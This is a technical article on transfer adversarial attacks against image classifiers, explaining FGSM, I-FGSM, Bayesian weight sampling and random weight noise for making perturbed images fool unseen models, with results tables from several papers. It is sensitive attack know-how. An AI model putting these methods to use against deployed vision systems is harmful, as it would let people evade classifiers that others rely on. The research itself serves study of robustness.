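# Bayesian weight sampling and random weight perturbation for transferable adversarial examples

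## Transfer attacks and why one surrogate is not enough

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has altered very slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. People often cannot see the alteration. Computing a good alteration requires access to the internals of the classifier under attack, called the target, which an attacker may not have. The attacker can instead compute the alteration on a different classifier, called the surrogate, and hope that it also fools the target. This is a transfer attack. Bayesian weight sampling and random weight perturbation are two related ways of making transfer attacks succeed more often. Both replace the single surrogate with many versions of it with different weights.

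A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that determine its output for a given input. The loss measures how far the output is from the correct label, and training lowers it by making small changes to the weights. An epoch is one full pass over the training images. A batch normalization layer rescales the network's intermediate values, called activations, using averages stored during training. If the weights later change, those averages no longer match the activations.

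### Budgets and success rates

Attacks work within a perturbation budget, written ε, because without a limit an attacker could simply replace the image with another. An L-infinity budget caps the change to each pixel value. An L2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so one pixel can change a lot if the others change little. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses L-infinity budgets of at most 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. People see changes of that size as faint noise, if they notice them at all.

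Later papers set very different limits on the size of the perturbation. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) allows 4/255 in L-infinity and 3 in L2 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, allows 16/255 in L-infinity. Success rates from the two papers are not directly comparable, because the second lets each pixel change four times as much.

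The success rate is the share of crafted examples that the target misclassifies, counted only over images it classified correctly before the attack. Otherwise, the target's ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks. Attacks are untargeted unless stated otherwise, so any wrong label counts. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder.

### One step by hand

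Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which takes a single step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y, w)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, w the weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

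An invented classifier for four-pixel images multiplies each pixel by a weight, sums the products, and adds 0.4 to get a score. It outputs "cat" if the score is positive. Its weights are (3, −2, 1, −2), and the input is an image of a cat with all four pixels at 0.5. The products sum to zero, so the score is 0.4 and the classifier is correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so each entry of the gradient has the opposite sign to its weight: (−, +, −, +). Moving each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its gradient sign gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6). The score is now −0.4, so the classifier no longer outputs "cat".

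Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, for a linear classifier like this one, no change within the L-infinity budget lowers the score more than FGSM's. The score drops by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so in a real photograph many invisible changes add up to a large change in the score. They hypothesized that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

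A target model with weights (4, −2, −3, 1) and the same constant also scores the original image at 0.4. It still classifies the altered image as a cat, with a score of 0.2, because the changes to the third and fourth pixels raise this model's score.

The iterative version, I-FGSM, comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who called it the basic iterative method. It repeats the step with a smaller size α, and after each step clips the image back inside the budget:

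$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y, w)\big)\Big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

On the toy classifier, I-FGSM gains nothing over a single step, since the gradient's signs never change and ten steps of 0.01 end at the same image as one step of 0.1. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, and I-FGSM can follow it. Wang and colleagues take ten steps of ε/10. Gubri and colleagues take fifty steps of ε/10, enough for the success rate on the target to level off.

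### Overfitting to the surrogate

I-FGSM is far better than FGSM at fooling the network it runs on, and often worse at fooling any other. An early report of this came from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, who concluded that single-step attacks were the better choice against an unseen model. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, put numbers on it. Examples crafted on the image network Inception v3 fooled Inception v3 itself 72.3% of the time with FGSM and 100% with I-FGSM. On a second network, ResNet-152, the order reversed: 25.3% for FGSM and 16.2% for I-FGSM. The pattern is still there in the 2026 benchmark:

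| Attack on a ResNet-50 surrogate | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |

Dong and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of underfitting and overfitting. FGSM assumes the loss is linear and so "underfits" the surrogate. I-FGSM greedily increases the loss at each step and ends at a local maximum specific to that network, much as a model trained on too little data learns the quirks of its sample. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion through theory. It proves that multi-step attacks produce perturbations with larger interactions, roughly the degree to which the changed pixels depend on one another for their effect, and links these to poorer transfer.

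Extra steps do not always reduce transfer. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested the results on six other networks. The iterative attack I-FGSM had an average success rate of 43.1% on those networks, compared with 30.5% for the single-step FGSM. But I-FGSM fooled the surrogate every time, so on average more than half of its successes did not transfer. All of these experiments show a gap between success on the surrogate and success on other networks, whichever attack transfers better.

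Part of the reason is that different networks' loss gradients can point in very different directions. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five ImageNet networks and found their gradients nearly orthogonal, so the direction that increases one network's loss fastest is almost no guide to the direction that does so for another. This casts doubt on Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks learn similar weights, which had been tested only on small datasets. The five networks did place the boundary around the correct label in roughly the same position. But on the one image whose surroundings Liu and colleagues plotted, VGG-16 also had a small hole inside the correct region that the other four lacked, and an adversarial example in such a hole fools only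 VGG-16.

Two ways to improve transfer are to change the attack's optimization method and to change the surrogate whose loss it maximizes. Dong and colleagues changed the method by adding momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients, which raised the success rate on ResNet-152 from 16.2% to 35.6%.

### Attacking several networks at once

Liu and colleagues hypothesized that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They averaged the output probabilities of four networks, crafted adversarial examples against the average, and tested them on a fifth network. In tests on 100 images, ResNet-152 correctly classified between 19% and 39% of the examples crafted on a single other network, depending on which one was used. It correctly classified none of those crafted on all four, although the perturbations were smaller. VGG-16 was the hardest network to fool using the other four,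 and it correctly classified 6% of the examples.

They also tried Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service whose model and training data they did not know. It returned labels unrelated to the picture for 57% of the targeted examples crafted on VGG-16 alone and 76% of those crafted on an ensemble.

An attacker who uses an ensemble has to train or find every member and compute a gradient from each one at every attack step. Gubri and colleagues call it prohibitive to train the members independently. Weight sampling aims to reduce both the training and the gradient computation.

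### The expected loss over weights

The single-surrogate attack and the ensemble attack are two cases of one problem. Let q be a probability distribution over weight settings, and let δ be the change to the image. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[L(x+\delta,\, y,\, w)\big]$$

that is, the change within the budget that gives the highest loss on average over weights drawn from q. If q puts all its probability on one setting, this is the ordinary attack. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten trained networks of the same architecture, this is an ensemble of ten. The methods that matter here choose a q with a great many settings in it, or infinitely many. For Gubri and colleagues and Li and colleagues the ideal q is the weight posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data and a prior, on the argument that the target's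 own weights resemble a draw from it.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a deep network. The Monte Carlo approach replaces it with the average over M weight samples, each of them a full setting of the weights:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L(x+\delta,\, y,\, w_i), \qquad w_i \sim q$$

Done literally, this costs M gradients per step, as an ensemble does. But I-FGSM takes many steps anyway, so the attacker can draw a new sample at each one and compute a single gradient:

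$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y, w_t)\big)\Big), \qquad w_t \sim q$$

The only difference from ordinary I-FGSM is the subscript on w. A fifty-step attack computes fifty gradients either way, but with the subscript they can come from up to fifty different models. Gubri and colleagues shuffle a finite set of samples and cycle through it. Li and colleagues describe drawing a new set at each iteration, as if the attacker had infinitely many surrogates.

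The toy classifier shows why this can work. We call the original surrogate A and add a surrogate B with weights (3, −1, −3, 1) and the same constant, 0.4. The table gives each model's score on four versions of the image. A negative score means the attack succeeded.

| Image | A | B | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One step of 0.1 on A | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| One step of 0.1 on the average of A and B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
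| A step of 0.05 on A, then one of 0.05 on B | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

In the last row, each step used only one model, yet the image fools a target that the attack on A alone did not. The gradients of A and B have the same sign for the first two pixels, so those pixels move the full 0.1. The signs differ for the other two pixels, which move out and come back. Over many steps, effects peculiar to one weight sample tend to cancel. This method is cruder than a true average, as the weaker scores in the last row show, and it needs enough steps for the cancellation to happen. FGSM has only one step, so Gubri and colleagues had to compute its gradient over all their samples together.

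### Where the weights come from and what the attacker needs

The saving applies to the attack itself. The attacker still has to obtain q, and the methods differ mostly in how they do so.

The method that needs the least compute adds random noise to the fixed weights of an already trained network, so it requires no further training. The noise is usually an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance for every weight and no correlation between weights. As the variance shrinks to zero, the attack reduces to the ordinary single-surrogate attack.

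A second approach uses some extra training to give the distribution a better shape. SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian) runs a trained network for some further epochs, saves checkpoints along the way and fits a Gaussian to them. Alternatively, the attacker can fine-tune the network so that it still classifies well after noise has shifted its weights. Li and colleagues combine the two methods. The approach that takes the most computation trains a network from scratch with a special procedure. In cSGLD (cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics), the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, repeatedly jumps back up. Each jump pushes the network towards a different mode, which is a low-loss region like those where ordinary training runs end up, and the procedure collects weight samples in each mode.

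Each new set of weights can also require a little extra computation. After drawing a sample from SWAG, Gubri and colleagues recomputed the stored batch-normalization averages with a forward pass over training data. This batch-norm refresh used the whole CIFAR-10 training set for each sample, or a random tenth of the ImageNet training set.

All of this assumes the attacker has either training data for the target's task or a model someone else trained on such data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers' report on a 2017 contest, describes the same setting, in which the attacker trains a model on the target's dataset, or on another from the same distribution, and never queries the target. It reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of the examples can then transfer, depending on the models and the data. The lack of queries distinguishes transfer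 attacks from other black-box attacks, which use the target's responses to search for an adversarial example.

Gubri and colleagues start with assumptions favourable to the attacker, who knows the target's architecture, its training set and a reasonable prior on its weights. In practice, knowing the prior means knowing the strength of the penalty on large weights in training. The attacker doesn't know the weights and gets no feedback from the target. Gubri and colleagues then drop the assumption that the architecture is known, and in those experiments they keep the target's architecture out of the surrogate set. Their targets are ordinary networks without any defence.

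## The argument for treating the unknown target as a draw from a weight posterior

Someone who trains the same architecture twice, on the same data and with the same code, gets two different networks. Each run starts from random weights and updates them on random batches of images, so the two runs end in different places. An attacker can therefore know exactly how the target's owner trained it and still not know its weights. Gubri and colleagues start from this uncertainty and argue roughly as follows:

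1. The attacker knows the target's architecture, its training data and its weight decay (the penalty on large weights), but not the weights themselves.
2. The target's weights are random, because initialization and batch order are random.
3. Training arrives at a given setting of the weights with roughly the probability that the weight posterior gives it.
4. The target is therefore roughly one draw from the posterior, and the best transferable example is the one that works best on average over the posterior.

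In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w|D)}\big[\,p(y \mid x+\delta,\, w)\,\big]$$

Here D is the training data and p(y | x+δ, w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the true class y. The average is the posterior predictive probability of y.

### Weight decay as a prior

Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to a likelihood times a prior, p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) p(w). The likelihood is high for weights that fit the training labels. The prior describes which weights were plausible before anyone saw the data, and an attacker might seem to have no way of knowing it. Ordinary training already contains one, however. A typical training run minimizes

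$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where N is the number of training images and λ is the weight decay. Multiplying by −N and taking the exponential turns this into

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, w) \;\times\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{N\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2\Big)$$

The product on the left is the likelihood. The factor on the right is the prior, which is, up to a constant, a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/(Nλ) for each weight. An attacker who knows λ therefore knows the prior. With 50,000 training images and a λ of 0.0001, the variance is 0.2, so about two thirds of the prior's probability for each weight lies within 0.45 of zero.

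### Whether training samples from the posterior

In the derivation above, the trained network is a peak of the posterior, not a random draw from it. The posterior measures how plausible it is that a given network produced the training labels, whereas the attacker needs to know how likely training on those labels was to end at that network. The two distributions agree only if training behaves like a posterior sampler, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

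Gubri and colleagues support treating the target as a posterior draw with two earlier results. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) showed that stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate keeps moving around an optimum, and that the distribution of the weights it visits approximates a posterior. Mingard and colleagues (2020) found a strong correlation between the probability that training arrives at a particular function and the posterior probability of that function. Their result concerns functions rather than weights, which is sufficient for the attacker because whether an adversarial example fools a network depends only on the function the network computes.

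Neither result fully covers the targets in the experiments. The CIFAR-10 targets, for instance, were trained with a learning rate that fell by a factor of ten every 75 epochs, while Mandt and colleagues' result assumes a constant learning rate and describes the region around a single optimum. Gubri and colleagues extend it by averaging over optima but do not prove that this extension holds. They list the premise as a threat to their study's validity and write that a definitive proof would strengthen it.

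### Unknown architectures, and the difference from ensembling

If the attacker does not know the architecture either, it becomes one more random variable. The attacker lists candidate architectures a, gives each a prior probability p(a), and averages over them:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid D)\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w|D,a)}\big[\,p(y \mid x, w, a)\,\big], \qquad p(a \mid D) \propto p(D \mid a)\,p(a)$$

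p(D|a) measures how well an architecture explains the training data, averaged over its possible weights. It is hard to compute, so Gubri and colleagues assume that it is about equal for all their candidate architectures. They call this a strong assumption, but defend it by arguing that the candidates are all widely used and suit the standard datasets. At each attack step they draw one weight sample per architecture and average the gradients.

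Gubri and colleagues also distinguish this approach, Bayesian model averaging, from ensembling. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is the true one and spreads probability across them only because nobody knows which it is. Ensembling combines models into a predictor more powerful than any of its members, which helps when none of the candidates is true. In ordinary image classification, the true model is the process that gives photographs their labels, and no network matches it exactly. In a transfer attack, the true model is the target. If the attacker knows the target's architecture, the target is certainly among the candidates, so Gubri and colleagues conclude that model averaging is the more natural choice.

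Their experiments suggest this condition matters less than the argument implies. When they tested on unknown architectures, the target was not among the models they averaged. Surrogates from cSGLD, which collects weight samples over repeated learning-rate cycles, still transferred better than ordinary networks to all five held-out ImageNet architectures.

A footnote in the same paper further limits the case for the posterior. An attacker who retrains the known architecture many times with the target's own optimizer draws from the exact distribution that produced the target. If the attacker has unlimited computing power and the attack's optimization succeeds, no surrogate can do better than these retrained models. In this argument, the posterior's only advantage over retraining is that it takes less computation.

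### Averaging probabilities or averaging losses

The objective above averages the probability of the true class, while the Monte Carlo attack described earlier averages the loss. Li and colleagues equate the change that minimizes the mean probability with the change that maximizes the mean loss. This holds if the loss is a decreasing linear function of the probability, such as 1 − p, but not for cross-entropy, −ln p, the usual loss for training classifiers.

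Suppose one surrogate gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. Their mean probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. The mean loss is never smaller than the loss of the mean probability, because −ln p is convex. The next table adds two possible outcomes of an attack that starts from this point.

| True-class probabilities | Mean loss | Loss of the mean probability |
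|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (start) | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.001 | 3.51 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.39 |

With only two classes, the outcome in the last row fools both surrogates, while the one in the middle row fools only the surrogate that was already wrong. The middle row scores better under an attack on the mean loss, and the last row scores better under an attack on the mean probability.

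The gradients differ in the same way. Write L₁ for the loss of the surrogate at 0.9 and L₂ for the loss of the surrogate at 0.1. Then

$$\nabla(\text{mean loss}) = 0.5\,\nabla L_1 + 0.5\,\nabla L_2, \qquad \nabla(\text{loss of mean}) = 0.9\,\nabla L_1 + 0.1\,\nabla L_2$$

The gradient of the loss of the mean probability puts nine times as much weight on the surrogate that still resists as on the fooled one, but the two surrogates' loss gradients differ in size. Classifiers turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives each loss gradient a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.1 for the resisting surrogate and 0.9 for the fooled one. If both surrogates' scores respond equally strongly to the pixels, the fooled surrogate contributes nine times as much to the gradient of the mean loss. In the gradient of the loss of the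 mean probability, the factors are 0.9 × 0.1 for the resisting surrogate and 0.1 × 0.9 for the fooled one, so both contribute equally.

The two objectives give the same step when each step uses one weight sample. For a single network, the direction that raises the loss fastest is also the direction that lowers the probability fastest, and I-FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. Gubri and colleagues use one sample per step against a known architecture, so the choice of objective doesn't change their steps. It matters when a step combines several networks, as in FGSM over all samples, an attack on several architectures, or the multi-network ensembles of Liu and colleagues, who averaged probabilities.

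*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) recommends using the loss of the mean prediction to attack Bayesian neural networks. Such a network predicts by averaging over weight samples, so the mean probability is the output the attacker wants to change. The advice is less compelling for transfer attacks, where the target is usually a single ordinary network. The mean loss estimates the loss on that network and the mean probability estimates its confidence in the true class, but neither is the attack's success rate.

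### Accurate posterior samples on MNIST

If transfer depends on the posterior, better posterior samples should make better surrogates. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) provides the most direct test because, given enough time, its samples come from the true posterior. It moves through weight space by simulating physical motion. Variational inference (VI) takes less compute but is less exact. It fits a simple distribution, here an independent Gaussian for each weight, to the posterior.

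Gubri and colleagues tried both on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. The table shows how often I-FGSM fooled a separately trained network of the same architecture. The last column gives the share of test images for which a single surrogate network's gradient had vanished (Euclidean length below 10⁻⁸) before the attack began.

| Surrogate | Success, L2 | Success, L-infinity | Vanished gradients |
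|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 2.7% | 1.2% | 85.6% |
| VI | 5.7% | 1.8% | 60.6% |
| One ordinary network | 44.2% | 58.8% | 77.6% |
| cSGLD | 99.2% | 61.8% | 4.6% |

HMC, which should sample the posterior most accurately, produced the worst surrogate. It also did worse than a single ordinary network when the targets were a larger fully connected network and a convolutional one. VI did somewhat better on a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units. Against a target of the same architecture, it narrowly beat a single ordinary network in L2, 15.5% to 15.3%, but did far worse in L-infinity, 3.2% to 34.0%.

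Most of the HMC gradients had vanished, and an attack can fail because the surrogate gives it no usable gradient. These results therefore may not contradict the idea that a more accurate posterior gives better transfer, even though they appear to. There are two competing explanations for the vanished gradients, one from Bayesian theory and one from computer arithmetic.

### The dispute over vanishing gradients

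Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that under certain conditions the loss gradient averages to zero over the true posterior. Their proof treats natural images as a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. A network that fits the data perfectly has zero loss everywhere on the sheet, so any loss gradient must point off it. If the network has enough parameters, every weight setting with gradient v has a counterpart that behaves identically on the sheet but has gradient −v. Both settings fit the data equally well, so under a flat prior they have the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

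The theorem assumes unlimited data, a very large and fully trained network, and samples from the true posterior. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, later proved a version for infinitely wide networks whose data lie on a flat sheet. They stress that only the gradient averaged over the posterior vanishes. The gradients of individual networks still vary, so a single network drawn from the posterior can still be vulnerable.

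Complete cancellation would undermine the transfer attack as well. If the target were a draw from such a posterior, its gradient would be as likely to be −v as v, and the attacker could not learn which from any number of surrogates. To a first approximation, no small change to the image would raise the expected loss on the target. Yet adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks, so the networks people train in practice must share some of their off-sheet gradients.

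Carbone and colleagues reported seeing the cancellation in practice. In networks trained with HMC and VI on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images), the averaged gradient shrank towards zero as they added posterior samples, while individual networks still had clear gradients. They also attacked the averaged prediction of the HMC samples on 500 MNIST images with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The Bayesian network classified 96% of the images correctly after FGSM and 97% after PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, but only 85% after random noise of the same size.

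Gubri and colleagues tested whether averaging caused the gradients to vanish. For the HMC networks in the table above, the share of vanished gradients was 85.6% both in individual networks and in an average of 15. Averaging made a clear difference only for the VI version of that small network, where the share rose from 60.6% to 82.0%. Ordinary networks, which involve no posterior, also lost most of their gradients on MNIST. On ImageNet, VI networks had almost no vanished gradients before averaging (0.15%) or after it (0.05%). Cancellation therefore cannot explain most of the vanishing on MNIST, and cancellation did not appear at all in the larger ImageNet networks.

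Feng and colleagues found a more ordinary cause in Carbone and colleagues' published code. The networks produced very large class scores. When the true class leads a single rival by 20, for example, 1 − p is about two billionths, and the loss gradient shrinks in proportion. With larger leads, the computer rounds it to zero. The code also applied softmax twice, once in the network and again in the attack's loss. For a ten-class network that is certain of its answer, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 into about 0.23, which distorts the gradient and weakens the attack. The attack also averaged the gradients of the individual losses when it should have used the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss.

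Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, removed the extra softmax and attacked the loss of the mean. Accuracy on the HMC networks fell to 11.6% after FGSM and 2.2% after PGD. The comparison with the original 96% and 97% is not exact, because Feng and colleagues report an attack budget of 0.3, three times that of Carbone and colleagues. But at 0.3 their own HMC networks were no more robust than ordinary ones. After PGD, the HMC version of a small convolutional network classified 0.6% of MNIST images correctly, and the ordinary version classified 1.1% correctly. Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments offered in support of the theorem, but not the theorem itself.

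This matters for the transfer results because Gubri and colleagues trained their HMC and VI networks on MNIST with Carbone and colleagues' code and settings. Oversized scores could explain why those surrogates failed. The share of vanished gradients alone does not explain this, since in the small network fewer gradients vanished for VI than for an ordinary network, yet VI transferred far worse. The ordinary network's gradients may have been tiny but not zero. I-FGSM in L-infinity can still use the sign of a tiny gradient, but not a gradient that the computer has rounded to zero. The cut-off of 10⁻⁸ counts both as vanished.

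Results on larger datasets also suggest that arithmetic is the cause. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, VI surrogates kept nearly all their gradients and were competitive. Relative to the computation needed to train them, they did better than independently trained networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm, but worse on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm.

### Posterior accuracy or useful diversity

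The MNIST failure is therefore weak evidence against the posterior argument. A result from Li and colleagues is stronger evidence that an accurate posterior is unnecessary. They added isotropic Gaussian noise to the weights of an ordinary trained ResNet-18, without fitting the noise to any data. On CIFAR-10, this raised I-FGSM's average success rate on six other networks from 43.1% to 57.4%. A real posterior is not isotropic, since a network tolerates large changes to some combinations of weights and only small changes to others. Li and colleagues used equal noise in all directions because they considered the distribution of targets nearly impossible to estimate.

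The shape of the distribution makes some difference. After fine-tuning the surrogate for noisy weights, Li and colleagues compared isotropic noise with a version that added a SWAG Gaussian fitted to training checkpoints. The average success rate rose from 79.0% to 83.4%, a much smaller gain than the 14 points from adding unfitted noise to the original network.

Methods with no Bayesian derivation can also match or beat Bayesian ones. Fast geometric ensembling does not try to sample a posterior; it saves a network every few epochs while the learning rate moves up and down. In Gubri and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, its surrogates beat those from cSGLD above a certain training budget. On ImageNet, it did worse than cSGLD, snapshot ensembles and independently trained networks. Snapshot ensembles restart the learning rate as cSGLD does but add no noise. All three of the better methods collect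 networks from several modes.

These comparisons favour diversity over posterior accuracy, but not every kind of diversity. Carbone and colleagues' geometry suggests that it might help to use networks that agree on real images but have different gradients off the sheet. Their individual peculiarities would cancel, leaving the directions they share, which are the most likely to work on the target. Carbone and colleagues argue that retraining on resampled data (the bootstrap) does not produce such differences, because it varies the networks along the sheet. Their argument is about defending a Bayesian network, so it would need a separate test for transfer.

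A direct test of posterior accuracy would use HMC samples as surrogates after correcting their scores. Feng and colleagues corrected the scores but attacked the Bayesian networks directly, and left transfer attacks on them to future work. A successful test would still cover only small models, because Gubri and colleagues could not scale HMC to their larger networks even on MNIST.

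## Adding random noise to the weights at each attack step

The cheapest way to get weight samples is to add random noise to a trained network's weights. The main setting is the standard deviation of the noise, σ. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. For every weight, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and add it to the weight.
2. If the network has batch normalization layers, recompute their stored averages for the new weights (the batch-norm refresh).
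3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
4. Move each pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the image back inside the budget.
5. Discard the noise and restore the original weights.

With w₀ for the trained weights and p for their number, steps 1, 3 and 4 are

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y, w_0 + e_t)\big)\Big), \qquad e_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I_p)$$

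Apart from the refresh, this costs hardly more than ordinary I-FGSM.

### Gains on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues tested this attack in *LGV* (2022), under the name "random directions", before introducing a method that collects checkpoints from extra training. Each of three runs used a different ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the noise had σ = 0.005. The attack ran for fifty steps, with one noisy copy per step, on 2,000 ImageNet images that all eight targets classified correctly. The budgets were 4/255 in L-infinity and 3 in L2. The table gives average success rates in percent.

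| Target | L-infinity, no noise | L-infinity, noise | L2, no noise | L2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 60.6 | 53.9 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6 | 40.5 | 37.9 | 55.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.8 | 39.9 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| WideResNet-50 | 31.5 | 44.4 | 40.5 | 59.7 |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 34.5 |
| VGG-19 | 16.6 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 31.5 |
| Inception v1 | 10.4 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 19.6 |
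| Inception v3 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Gubri and colleagues report gains of 1.1 to 20.8 percentage points, while the rounded averages above give 1.3 to 20.5. The smallest gain, on Inception v3 in L-infinity, is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. In L2, the noise multiplied the success rate by about 1.4 to 1.5 on every target, so targets that were hard to fool without it remained hard to fool.

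The noise changed the surrogate's gradients in ways that helped the attack but hardly affected its accuracy on ordinary images. The fifty noisy copies together classified 76.17% of test images correctly, compared with 76.14% for the original network.

Li and colleagues used the same kind of noise, with σ = 0.012, to raise the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 43.1% to 57.4%, as described above. The rate rose on all six targets, from 12.7% to 19.6% on PyramidNet, the hardest, and from 58.0% to 75.4% on ResNeXt, the easiest. They also attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, again without fine-tuning the surrogate. The next table gives their success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs.

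| Target | FGSM | FGSM, noise | I-FGSM | I-FGSM, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 34.4 | 49.9 | 39.2 | 66.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 27.1 | 40.1 | 29.2 | 55.6 |
| Inception v3 | 21.5 | 33.8 | 15.6 | 31.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 34.4 | 49.9 | 35.6 | 63.5 |
| MobileNet v2 | 36.9 | 51.2 | 37.9 | 64.8 |
| SENet-154 | 17.8 | 28.0 | 17.7 | 38.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 24.5 | 37.3 | 26.2 | 49.3 |
| WRN-101 | 24.8 | 38.0 | 27.2 | 52.4 |
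| PNASNet | 15.5 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 27.0 |
| MNASNet | 34.4 | 48.5 | 35.6 | 61.9 |
| Average | 27.1 | 40.2 | 27.7 | 51.1 |

Without noise, fifty steps transferred barely better than one, but with noise they led by 11 points. This would be expected if the extra steps had been overfitting to the surrogate's particular weights. On the surrogate itself, I-FGSM succeeded every time with or without noise.

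These gains are larger than those in *LGV*, but the two experiments differ. Li and colleagues allowed each pixel to change twice as much and attacked mostly different targets. They also describe drawing a set of noisy copies at each step, whereas Gubri and colleagues used one, so Li and colleagues' attack may have computed more gradients.

The gain from weight noise seems to depend a good deal on the choice of targets. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) kept the ResNet-50 architecture and the 8/255 budget but switched to ten targets, including four vision transformers. Ordinary I-FGSM had an average success rate of 20.5%. Adding noise to both the weights and the input image raised this to 45.1%, 17 points more than weight noise alone. Weight noise alone must therefore have reached about 28%, a gain of less than 8 points,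 compared with 23 on the earlier set of targets.

### One noisy copy is not enough

Gubri and colleagues ruled out the possibility that a noisy version of their ResNet-50 is simply a better surrogate than the clean one. They moved its weights in ten random directions, one at a time, and ran the entire attack on each displaced network. None of the directions improved transfer, and the adversarial examples became steadily weaker as the displacement grew.

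The benefit therefore comes from changing the noise between steps, so that the peculiarities of individual copies cancel out, as they did in the toy classifier. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues drew all their weight samples before the attack began and found that success rates rose with the number of samples.

### Noise on the image gradient does not help

Gubri and colleagues tested adding noise to the gradient instead of the weights, which takes far fewer resources because it needs no second copy of the network and no refresh. The noise was Gaussian and independent for each pixel. It did not improve the success rate at any standard deviation they tried, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻², which suggests that random variation between steps is not enough on its own.

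Their explanation starts from how the image gradient depends on the weights. Write g(w) for the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y, w) at a fixed image x. For small noise e, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$g(w_0 + e) \approx g(w_0) + J e, \qquad J = \frac{\partial g}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w_0}$$

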